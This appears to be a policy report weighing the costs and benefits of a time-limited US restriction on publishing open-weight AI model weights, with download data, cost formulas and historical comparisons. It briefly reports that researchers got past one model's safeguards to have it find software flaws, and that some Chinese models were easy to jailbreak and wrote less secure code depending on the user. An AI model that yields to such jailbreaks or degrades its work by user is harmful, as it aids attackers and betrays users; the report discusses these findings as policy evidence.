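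There are other signs that the US government is paying attention to biological risks. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on a July policy that makes researchers, institutions and funders responsible for assessing risky work. CGSR's workshop found renewed interest in deterring biological attacks at the Pentagon, which had shown little evident concern two years earlier.

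Governments cut health and research budgets sharply in 2025, and the United States closed major programmes, even though four leading AI companies disclosed that year that their models had expert-level biological knowledge. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that the cuts and closures disrupted work on tests, drugs and vaccines. Its January 2026 report was too early to show whether funding recovered later that year, but the November screening policy still makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, because screening is only one of many defences.

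NIST's budget is small compared with the cost of a vaccine programme, and the screening policy has a fixed date in October 2027. If Congress doesn't fund NIST's work, suppliers may have no verified screening tools by then, and delaying a model's release until that month would gain much less protection than the timetable implies.

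## Counting what the restriction costs at home

A restriction on publishing weights does harm at home whether or not it delays anything. American developers lose users to foreign rivals, some customers pay more or have to send private data to someone else's servers, and researchers wait for models they want to study. If enough people build on foreign models in the meantime, the country may lose influence that is hard to win back. Only some of these effects have been measured well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so most estimates are rough.

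### Users that American developers could lose

American developers lost their lead in open models even though no restriction was in place. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

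Other counts cover different models and periods. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* puts China's share of downloads of all kinds of models over a year at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the United States' share at 36.5%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a wider gap among popular new models, using figures from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study that removed duplicate downloads.

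| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| All Hugging Face downloads | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| New adaptations of leading models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Use of open models through OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% |

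The first row and the last two come from Lambert and Brand. The American share of adaptations is the remainder after subtracting the Chinese and European shares. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts once, while an automated test that downloads a small model every night counts hundreds of times. But China leads on all five measures, and its lead is largest on those closest to actual use.

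So a restriction could lose American developers the roughly quarter to a third of the open-model market they still hold, plus any share they might otherwise win back. They can still attract users when they publish a good model. Lambert and Brand set download targets for models by size, and found that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the target for their size. DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of the target for its size.

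The direct loss of income would be small, since developers give the weights away. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek, one of the world's best-known open developers, took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $10 million a month. An American company with the same revenue would lose about $30 million if it earned nothing for three months.

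That calculation leaves out the main reason companies publish weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, built an economic model of developers' choices from Hugging Face data and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers publish anyway because they expect to gain later. A restriction that delayed every American model would reduce those later gains, which are much harder to estimate than three months of revenue.

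### What businesses and their customers would pay

Open models are cheap because any company with servers can offer them, and competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models there cost about six times as much as open ones on average but had 80% of the usage and over 95% of the revenue.

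Nagle and Yue's most quoted figure is that open models could save users $24.8 billion a year. Opponents of a restriction should be careful with this number, because users were not actually saving that money. It is the estimated saving if people paying for a closed model switched to an open one that was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. A better starting point for judging a restriction is their estimate of what it would cost existing users of open models to move to closed ones, which is between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

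It is still too high, because Chinese and French models would remain available. If S is the yearly saving from all open models, a is the American share of their use and m is the number of months for which the restriction holds American models back, then

cost to users = S × a × m / 12

If the American share is 27.3%, the highest consistent with Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter figures, the cost is $96 million to $336 million a year, or $8 million to $28 million a month. This assumes that the restriction withdraws every American open model and that all users of those models move to closed ones. But people would keep the weights they had already downloaded, and many would switch to Qwen at little extra cost.

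The estimate is too low in other ways. It uses 2025 spending, and the market has grown a great deal since. If spending were five times higher, the upper figure would be about $1.7 billion a year. Nagle and Yue left out what companies gain by adapting a model to their own work, and they warn that this could be worth more than the savings they measured. The formula also omits any effect on the price of closed models, whose developers might charge more if they had fewer open rivals.

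Some of the cost is also a transfer within the country. When an American company pays an American developer more for a closed model, the developer gains about what the company loses, minus the cost of the extra computing. The loss to the country as a whole is therefore smaller than the loss to users. Some of the people who save money on American open models live abroad, so their losses are not a domestic cost.

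Open models are spreading among businesses, but from a low base. According to Nolan, Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. PyTorch cites research commissioned by Meta in which about 63% of companies used open models. The figures could both be right if many companies run a model on their own machines or use one for something minor, since neither would show up in Ramp's figure.

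Nolan gives two examples of companies with more at stake. Thomson Reuters built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job it had previously given to Claude. The legal software company Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 that it says beats leading closed models on complex legal tasks. Both companies started from Chinese weights, so an American restriction on publication would not have affected either.

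The companies with the most to lose are those that need to run a model on their own hardware and won't use a Chinese one. A defence contractor or a hospital might be in this position, but nobody has published a count of such companies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that in government tests, Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A company that refuses to use Chinese models could choose an older American model, one from France's Mistral, or a closed model on outside servers.

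Small developers also depend on other people's weights. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for about 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that many of them shrink or adapt models so that ordinary users can run them. Most can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they would work on Chinese weights if American ones were unavailable.

### What researchers would lose

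A scientist who uses a closed model can't be sure that the developer will keep it available, and can't look inside it. With open weights, other scientists can rerun the same experiment years later. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that the researchers had used a language model. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for 22%, Llama for 8.6% and gpt-oss for 0.7%.

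Those averages combine countries with very different usage. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Of the papers with no such link, 18.5% used other open-weight models, twice the share that used Chinese ones. Researchers outside China therefore depend more on Western weights than the download figures suggest.

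But they don't depend much on the newest ones. Llama still appears in far more single-family papers than gpt-oss, even though Meta's most popular Llama models came out in 2024. Delaying a new model's release by a few months would do little harm to a sociologist who uses a language model to sort survey answers.

A restriction would do more harm to researchers who study the models themselves, for example to find out why a safeguard fails. The models that a government most wants to restrict are the ones these researchers most need to examine. The government could let selected laboratories hold the weights under security controls, but a leak becomes more likely as more laboratories have them. Meta's first Llama model leaked after the company shared the weights with approved researchers.

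### The July letter and the argument about China

Companies made their case against restriction in an open letter dated July 24, 2026, which Microsoft hosts. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the first signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The list later grew to more than 200, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories make three economic claims. Open weights let a business or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They create competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. They also protect customers from being locked in to one supplier, because a customer who has the weights can keep them or move them to another host. The signatories also argue that open weights help security because outsiders can find and fix weaknesses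 in models they can inspect. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would push innovation overseas.

The first three claims are sound as far as they go, and the price data support them. But the letter contains no estimate of how much any of this is worth, and it argues against prohibition without discussing a delay of a few months. Its signatories also accept that nobody can recall weights once they are out. Many of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and several of the smaller signatories are in the business of hosting them. (Interconnects AI, where Lambert and Brand work, signed too.)

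Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more broadly that shutting down American open releases would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt an open one to their own languages, laws and software. The country whose models they choose will gain business and influence over technical standards. Developers have already made more than 200,000 models from China's Qwen.

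The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how such a lead could reinforce itself. Cheap open models help Chinese companies use AI in factories, logistics and robots, which generates real-world data. If that data improves the next models, a country that falls behind may find it hard to catch up even after it lifts its restriction.

This is the most serious of the possible costs, and the hardest to estimate. Lambert and Brand's figures suggest that ordinary users, at least, are not very loyal. Europe had 58% of new adaptations in January 2024, mostly because of Mistral, and 4% two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% to zero in a year.

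Supporters of open release can read these numbers as a warning that a developer who stops publishing good models loses its users within months. But the same numbers also show that a country can win users back quickly with a better model. Companies that have built products on a model, as Thomson Reuters and Harvey have, will probably switch more slowly than people who choose a model from a menu. A two-month delay that ends in a good release should therefore do little lasting damage, but a policy that keeps American models out of the lead for years could do a lot.

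The Manhattan Institute paper attributes the American shortfall partly to unpredictable releases. Developers can't plan around American open models because companies release them as one-off events, whereas Chinese ones are cheap and come out regularly. The paper proposes giving leading closed developers legal permission to cooperate on security, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so even this plan for more American open weights would hold back a model that failed.

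### Who gains, and the charge of protectionism

Foreign open-weight developers would gain most clearly from an American restriction, because they would pick up users who want open weights. Closed American developers could gain too, which is why critics suspect their motives. According to PPC Land, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". PPC Land also cites an anonymous source who told Axios that leading AI companies, or groups allied with them, had been asking officials every three to five months to ban open-source models.

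Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a ban would give a small group of American companies a "legally protected moat" and reduce their incentive to fix their own security. Stout also argues that if officials think Chinese companies are dumping (selling below cost to ruin competitors), they should have to prove it under trade law. Stout doubts that they could, because dumping requires raising prices later to recover the losses, and it is hard to raise the price of a file that people already have. The *Two Loops* paper suggests that a government might be content to recover the money through stronger factories instead. That would still be a reason for a trade case, but it would provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

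On July 27, Dario Amodei replied to the accusation that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, but it could still benefit because failed safeguards are much easier to fix on a closed model.

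Companies have not split neatly into closed developers on one side and open ones on the other. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest closed rivals, both signed the July letter. That would be odd if they expected large profits from a ban, although signing a popular letter is easy.

The charge is also much stronger against a ban on *using* Chinese models than against a restriction on *publishing* American ones, because only the ban would remove the cheapest competitors from the American market. The restriction would instead hold back Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Even if every user of an American open model moved to a closed one, they would spend at most $336 million more a year by the earlier calculation, under 1% of the $35.1 billion that Nagle and Yue used as the size of the 2025 market. A government could reduce the suspicion further by having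 someone other than the closed developers set the threshold and run the tests.

### What the June 2026 order cost

The closest recent case is the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after it stopped.

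The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If that finding is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

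The financial damage seems to have been brief. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded, according to the press article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the August figure at 43.8%. Anthropic also launched a cheaper model in late July, which may have helped. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central estimate of the company's value, which stayed at about $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic estimate fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order.

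Loss of trust abroad could last longer, and Ramp's figures can't show it because they cover only American businesses. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on the day access returned, thought the trust would be hard to repair. Besides Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, they list an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, built on Qwen, and a Japanese model that its developer advertised as free of export-control risk. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as leading American models. These announcements show that rivals saw a chance to win customers, but not how many customers left.

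Anthropic still treats a repeat as a risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from similar measures. The prospectus also mentions possible material revenue losses, but in reference to the government's actions against the company in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a drawback that outlasted the order.

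A restriction on weights would do a different kind of harm from the June order, so the order's 19 days of disruption are a poor guide to the harm from 19 days of delay. The order switched off a service that people were already using. Nobody can switch off weights that people have downloaded, so a company waiting for a new open model would keep its old one and lose only the improvement. A rule against publishing to anyone would also avoid the checks on users' nationality that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says companies now need to consider.

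A restriction on weights could be worse in one respect. After June, a foreign customer who worried about losing access to American AI could protect itself by running an open-weight model. If the American government also held back American weights, that customer's best option would be a Chinese or French model.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The American government has tried before to restrict exports of software that other countries also made. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments, criminals and terrorists. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American standard, DES, which used 56-bit keys, had 65,536 times as many.

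Foreign companies sold encryption products that export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), a study by researchers at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, found 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. The controls still had some effect, because many people abroad used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system and would not have looked for a separate program.

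Estimates of the losses varied widely. The Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group, warned that American companies could lose $60 billion in sales and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute put the cost to the economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. In its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, much more cautiously estimated lost sales of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The larger forecasts depended on how many foreign customers would reject a whole computer system because of its encryption, a number nobody could observe. American companies still dominated the world software market when the controls ended, so the most dire warnings look exaggerated.

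The council did find that the controls had helped intelligence agencies by slowing the spread of strong encryption around the world, though outsiders can't measure how much because the details are secret. The controls had also slowed its spread inside the United States, where it was legal, because companies disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. The council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended relaxing the controls in steps without abolishing them.

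The government did roughly that. In 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems through which the authorities could recover keys. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. By then online shopping needed good encryption, foreign products were plentiful, and keys short enough to export under the old limits could be broken quickly. A graduate student had broken a 40-bit key in three and a half hours in 1997, and a machine costing under $250,000 broke DES, a 56-bit cipher, in less than three days the following year. The government was also fighting lawsuits over whether computer code was protected speech.

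Some of the damage lasted much longer than the controls. Programmers had built the weak export versions of encryption into web software and never fully removed them. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak keys. The flaw, which they named FREAK, exposed users in the United States as well as abroad.

The comparison with AI weights is imperfect. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so delaying it left them less safe from the first day, whereas a dangerous AI model helps attackers as well as defenders. Delaying the publication of weights also doesn't force anyone to ship a deliberately weakened product. The parallel is closer on timing, because a limit on model weights would also go out of date, and faster than the 40-bit limit did. That limit made some sense when officials chose it, but it stayed the same while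 computers got faster and foreign products got better.

### What a narrower restriction would cost

Much of the opposition is to a permanent ban on releasing the weights of any advanced model. A narrower rule would cover only models that test above a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and would delay their release for a limited time. The delay could end early for any model once an equivalent foreign model was released.

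Such a rule would not affect most open models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the flagship American releases of 2026 have hundreds of billions. Few of the large models would have been covered either, and a threshold set at roughly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would have covered no American open-weight release up to September.

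| Cost | Under a permanent ban on advanced open weights | Under a narrow, temporary rule | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for users | Up to $336 million a year at 2025 spending | Up to $28 million for each month, and far less if only one model is held back | When the model comes out |
| No American model to run privately | Serious for those who reject Chinese models | A wait for the newest model only | When the model comes out |
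| Research on the most capable models | Lost, except through selected laboratories | Delayed by months | When the model comes out |
| Testing and paperwork | Small, since the answer is always no | Falls on every developer near the threshold | When the government repeals the rule |
| Developers' users and reputation | Lost for as long as the ban lasts | Small after one delay, larger if it happens every time | Possibly years later |
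| Investment in American open models | Mostly stops | Falls if companies can't predict the outcome | Possibly years later |

Shortening the delay reduces the costs in the first three rows roughly in proportion. It doesn't do the same for the last two, because an open model is worth most to its developer while it is one of the best available. That period can be very short, so a delay that looks modest to an official can take away most of what the developer hoped to gain. If a two-month rule had applied to Muse Spark Open, for example, Meta would have published a model that Amazon had already beaten.

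A company deciding whether to spend a large sum training an open model also has to allow for the chance that the government will block its release. The restriction could therefore lead to fewer open models even in a year when it blocks none. This loss would be almost impossible to measure, since nobody can count the models that companies decided not to make.

A government can lower this cost by making the rule predictable. It could publish the threshold in advance, test models before they are finished so that the tests add little delay, and set a date after which developers may publish a model unless officials renew the restriction. It could also compare the threshold with the best foreign open model every month or so, to keep it from becoming outdated as the 40-bit limit did. Developers would still face some risk, and companies with large legal departments would cope with it better than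 start-ups like Thinking Machines Lab.

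## Weighing the delay against the cost

A government that expects a restriction to gain it some months, and has a rough idea of the cost, still has to estimate how much harm the delay would prevent. Nobody can measure that in advance, but a simple calculation shows which facts matter most. The calculation below uses invented numbers and doesn't estimate the effect of any real restriction.

### How much harm a delay prevents

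Suppose that when a dangerous ability becomes openly available, attackers who use it start doing harm worth h dollars a month. Defenders respond by fixing software, screening DNA orders and so on, and each month of their work removes the same fraction of the harm that remains. After t months of work, the harm per month is

h × e^(−t/T)

T is how many months of work on the defences it takes to reduce the harm to about 37% of its starting level. If T is 6, the harm halves roughly every four months, and if T is 48, it takes almost three years to halve.

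Without a restriction, adding up the harm over all later months gives

total harm = h × T

Now suppose a restriction delays the open release by D months. Defenders can work during the delay, but perhaps more slowly than they would under attack. Let a be their pace during the delay, as a fraction of the pace they would keep after the release. By the time the ability becomes open, they have done the equivalent of aD months of work, so the harm starts at h × e^(−aD/T) instead of h. It then shrinks at the usual rate, which makes the total h × T × e^(−aD/T). Subtracting this from the total without a restriction gives

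harm avoided = h × T × (1 − e^(−aD/T))

A restriction that causes a five-month delay avoids 3.4 months' worth of the initial harm, or 57% of the total, if defences improve quickly (T = 6) and defenders work at full pace (a = 1). If defences improve slowly (T = 48) and defenders work at the same pace, it avoids 4.7 months' worth, but this is only 10% of the total. The restriction avoids no harm if defenders do nothing during the delay (a = 0).

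The delay prevents more harm when defences improve slowly. As in the biological case, defenders working at full pace finish on the same date with or without the restriction, so the restriction just removes the first five months of harm. That harm would stay close to h for all five months if defences improved slowly, but would shrink a good deal by the fifth month if they improved quickly.

A delay doesn't help defenders who do nothing with it, because the same attacks just happen five months later. Inaction by defenders is therefore a strong objection to a delay. Slow defence is a weak objection, because slow defenders still benefit from the extra time.

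### Subtracting the cost

Let c be the cost of each month of delay and L a lasting cost that doesn't depend on its length, such as investment that developers cancel. The restriction is worth having if

h × T × (1 − e^(−aD/T)) > c × D + L

Suppose c is $200 million and L is zero, so five months cost $1 billion. The last column below gives the initial harm per month at which the benefit equals the cost.

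| Defences (T) | Defenders' pace (a) | Harm avoided, in months' worth of h | Share of total harm | Break-even h, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 3.4 | 57% | $295 million |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 2.0 | 34% | $490 million |
| 48 months | 1 | 4.7 | 10% | $211 million |
| 48 months | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5% | $410 million |
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |

The defenders' pace matters much more to the break-even point than the speed at which defences improve. Halving the pace adds about $200 million to the break-even point in both cases. If h is $295 million and T is 6, getting defenders from half pace to full pace prevents about $400 million of extra harm over the five months, so a government could sensibly spend up to about that much on doing so.

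A cost of $200 million a month is deliberately high. The earlier estimate was that users would pay at most $28 million a month even under a complete ban, though it left out several things that nobody has measured. At $28 million a month, a restriction with T = 6 and defenders working at full pace would break even at an h of only $41 million.

The length of the delay matters too, especially if there is a lasting cost. The next table keeps T at 6, a at 1 and c at $200 million.

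| Delay gained | Harm avoided, in months' worth of h | Break-even h, no lasting cost | Break-even h, $500 million lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | None |
| 1 month | 0.9 | $217 million | $760 million |
| 3 months | 2.4 | $254 million | $466 million |
| 6 months | 3.8 | $316 million | $448 million |
| 12 months | 5.2 | $463 million | $559 million |

If a restriction has no lasting cost, short delays are the best value, because the first months of delay prevent the most harm. If it does have a lasting cost, very short delays become poor value. When a government loses $500 million of investment to gain one month, the harm must be more than three times as high to justify the restriction as it would have to be without that loss.

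If the restriction causes no delay, it has no benefit, however great the harm. Blocking a domestic model for two months would still cost $400 million in this example, plus any lasting cost.

The forecasts for 2027 were no delay, one month and six months. If a government assigns them probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average harm avoided is 1.4 months' worth of h, and two-thirds of that comes from the six-month forecast. The case for a restriction therefore depends mostly on the possibility that Chinese developers fall well behind. A government could reasonably prepare the rule now and put it into force only if they start to do so.

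### Harms and attackers the formula leaves out

The formula treats harm as a steady monthly flow, which suits ransomware better than pandemics. A rare disaster can be converted into a monthly figure by multiplying its cost by its chance of happening in a month. A one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of a $295 billion disaster gives an h of $295 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, h is $29.5 million, and a restriction costing $200 million a month is far from worth it. Nobody can tell from the evidence on biology which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so people who agree on everything else can still disagree about the restriction. Some people would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster that kills millions, and the formula does not account for that.

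It also counts harm next year as equal to harm today. Economists usually discount later harm a little, so even a delay that defenders waste has some value. At a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing all the harm by five months reduces it by about 2%. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses 35% a year in an economic model of open-weight releases, which raises the reduction to almost 14%. A high discount rate can therefore make a restriction look useful when it has only postponed the attacks.

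A more serious omission is that some attackers already have the ability. A state agency might have stolen a model, distilled one or built its own. The restriction doesn't delay harm by such an agency, so h should include only harm by people who would lack the ability without released weights. If 40% of the expected harm comes from groups that already have the ability, the break-even point rises from $295 million to about $490 million.

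Commey builds this difference into the model by separating three groups: skilled attackers, who look for substitutes; opportunists, who mostly use what is easy to get; and the many defenders who have no special access. Each group finds a substitute at some average rate λ, and the chance of still being without one after t years is e^(−λt). With the paper's illustrative rates, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After five months, roughly 33% of skilled attackers would have found one, compared with 25% of defenders.

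At those rates, a restriction delays defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because publication also gives the ability to opportunists, who may be numerous and have no other way to get it. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter some opportunists. The months of delay protect people mainly from criminals and impulsive individuals, and much less from foreign intelligence services.

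Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Widening the range raised the share for permanent control to 32.3%, and narrowing it cut the share to 7.7%. The exercise is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that theory alone favours one policy.

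### Giving defenders a head start

Publishing weights also helps defenders, and the formula captures this only through *a*. If defenders need the weights, a restriction slows them during the delay. If they get early access to a strong closed model, they may work as fast as they would after the release, or faster.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access as a game between an attacker and a defender racing over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the patch once it ships. A developer decides when each side gets a new AI model.

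Upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview makes attacks more frequent and barely changes the defender's losses, because the attacker's shorter route also gets faster. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall by more than a quarter. Withholding the new model from both sides gives the defender no advantage.

The best head start in the main version of the game is 24 weeks (168 days), 25 days longer than open developers took to roughly match Mythos Preview. But that length depends on an assumed cost of delay, and it drops to 12 weeks if the players compete over one flaw instead of two. The estimates of what each model can do come from five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1 with different instructions. The game also leaves out rival developers, who might publish an equal model before the head start ends. The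 game is decent evidence that early access for defenders is better than withholding a model from everyone, but poor evidence for any particular number of weeks.

Commey does allow for attackers who find a substitute early. If defenders deploy their protection at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that a defender finishes first within a head start of τ years is

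μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With the paper's illustrative rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a five-month head start gives a 55% chance. Extending it to a year raises the chance to 70%, and even an unlimited head start gives only 72%. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the five-month figure to 77%, so in this example a government would do better to help defenders work twice as fast than to extend their head start.

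A long head start can be almost worthless if defenders are slow and attackers are quick. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a full year's head start gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first. The formula also assumes that attackers search independently, but a foreign open release gives all of them the ability on the same day. A calculation for a real restriction would have to include the date of that release.

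### What a government can learn by waiting

A delay allows time for defensive work. A government may also be unsure whether a model is dangerous, and it can use the time to find out. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more can justify postponing an irreversible decision.

Their argument grew out of environmental choices. A government that preserves a forest can still clear it later, but one that clears it can't get the original forest back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that an ordinary cost-benefit study replaces uncertain future benefits with their average and treats the decision as one to be made now. This ignores the chance to make a better choice after learning more. The gain from keeping that choice open is the option value, and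 it doesn't depend on disliking risk.

Publishing weights has the same structure, since a government can permit publication later but can't undo it. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and would do $4 billion of harm. Publishing now would gain an average of $200 million, so an ordinary study would recommend it. But suppose two months of tests, at $200 million a month, would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The government would then publish only if the model were safe, which is 80% likely. Waiting would gain an average of $800 million minus the $400 million cost, or $400 million, which is twice the gain from publishing now.

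The option to keep a forest lasts as long as nobody cuts the trees down. The option to keep an AI ability closed expires when a developer in a holdout country publishes an equal model, and the government can't prevent that. Let q be the chance that this happens before the tests end. If it does, the harm from a dangerous model comes anyway, and the government may as well allow the domestic release. The average result of waiting, in millions of dollars, becomes

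(1 − q) × 800 + q × 200 − 400 = 400 − 600q

Waiting is better than publishing now only if q is below one in three. The example slightly understates the value of waiting because it ignores the two months in which nobody had the dangerous ability. It also overstates that value by assuming that a model still closed after two months stays closed forever.

Waiting also has no option value unless somebody learns something. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. A two-month pause is useless if officials spend it arguing about jurisdiction, just as it is if defenders do nothing. The chapter also notes that either choice can be irreversible. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and neither can the chance to prevent warming that happens while governments wait.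 A restriction on weights can likewise make the country lose a place in the open-model market that it may not regain, and L should include that loss.

A government can also learn from publication. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using it more widely. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company can expand, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives, when the company may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result still holds when the extra time is used to reduce the danger.

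This supports a limit that officials revise as evidence arrives, rather than a fixed ban. Such a limit fits weights imperfectly, because a developer can expand access to a closed model gradually but can only release weights all at once. Gated access is the closest substitute for a gradual release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies companies deciding whether to adopt AI, makes a similar case for small trials. Faster expected progress can make AI more valuable to a company but full adoption today less attractive, and a pilot lets the company learn without committing fully.

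Rivals make waiting less attractive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt both sides equally. Because each side would suffer the disaster whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect their decisions about when to move. That result depends on the loser getting almost nothing. A country that delays publishing weights still has its closed models and can publish later, so the pressure to go first is much weaker. Tan's reasoning does apply to harm that a foreign release will cause anyway, so a government should count only the harm that a delay prevents in the months before that release.

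### Terms for a time-limited restriction

A restriction is more likely to be worth its cost if defenders work quickly, and if the rule blocks few models and expires when the delay ends. Five terms would help meet these conditions. Each can fail, and a government should decide in advance how it would detect a failure.

The rule should name the ability it restricts by stating the task, the test and the score that make a model dangerous, since terms like "advanced" and "high-risk" are too vague. The choice of score can decide when the restriction ends. If the United States had been restricting models with Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, a rule based on the average ExploitBench score would have ended the restriction when GLM-5.3 came out in August. A rule based on how many flaws a model could exploit completely might have kept it in place, since GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos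 Preview on that measure.

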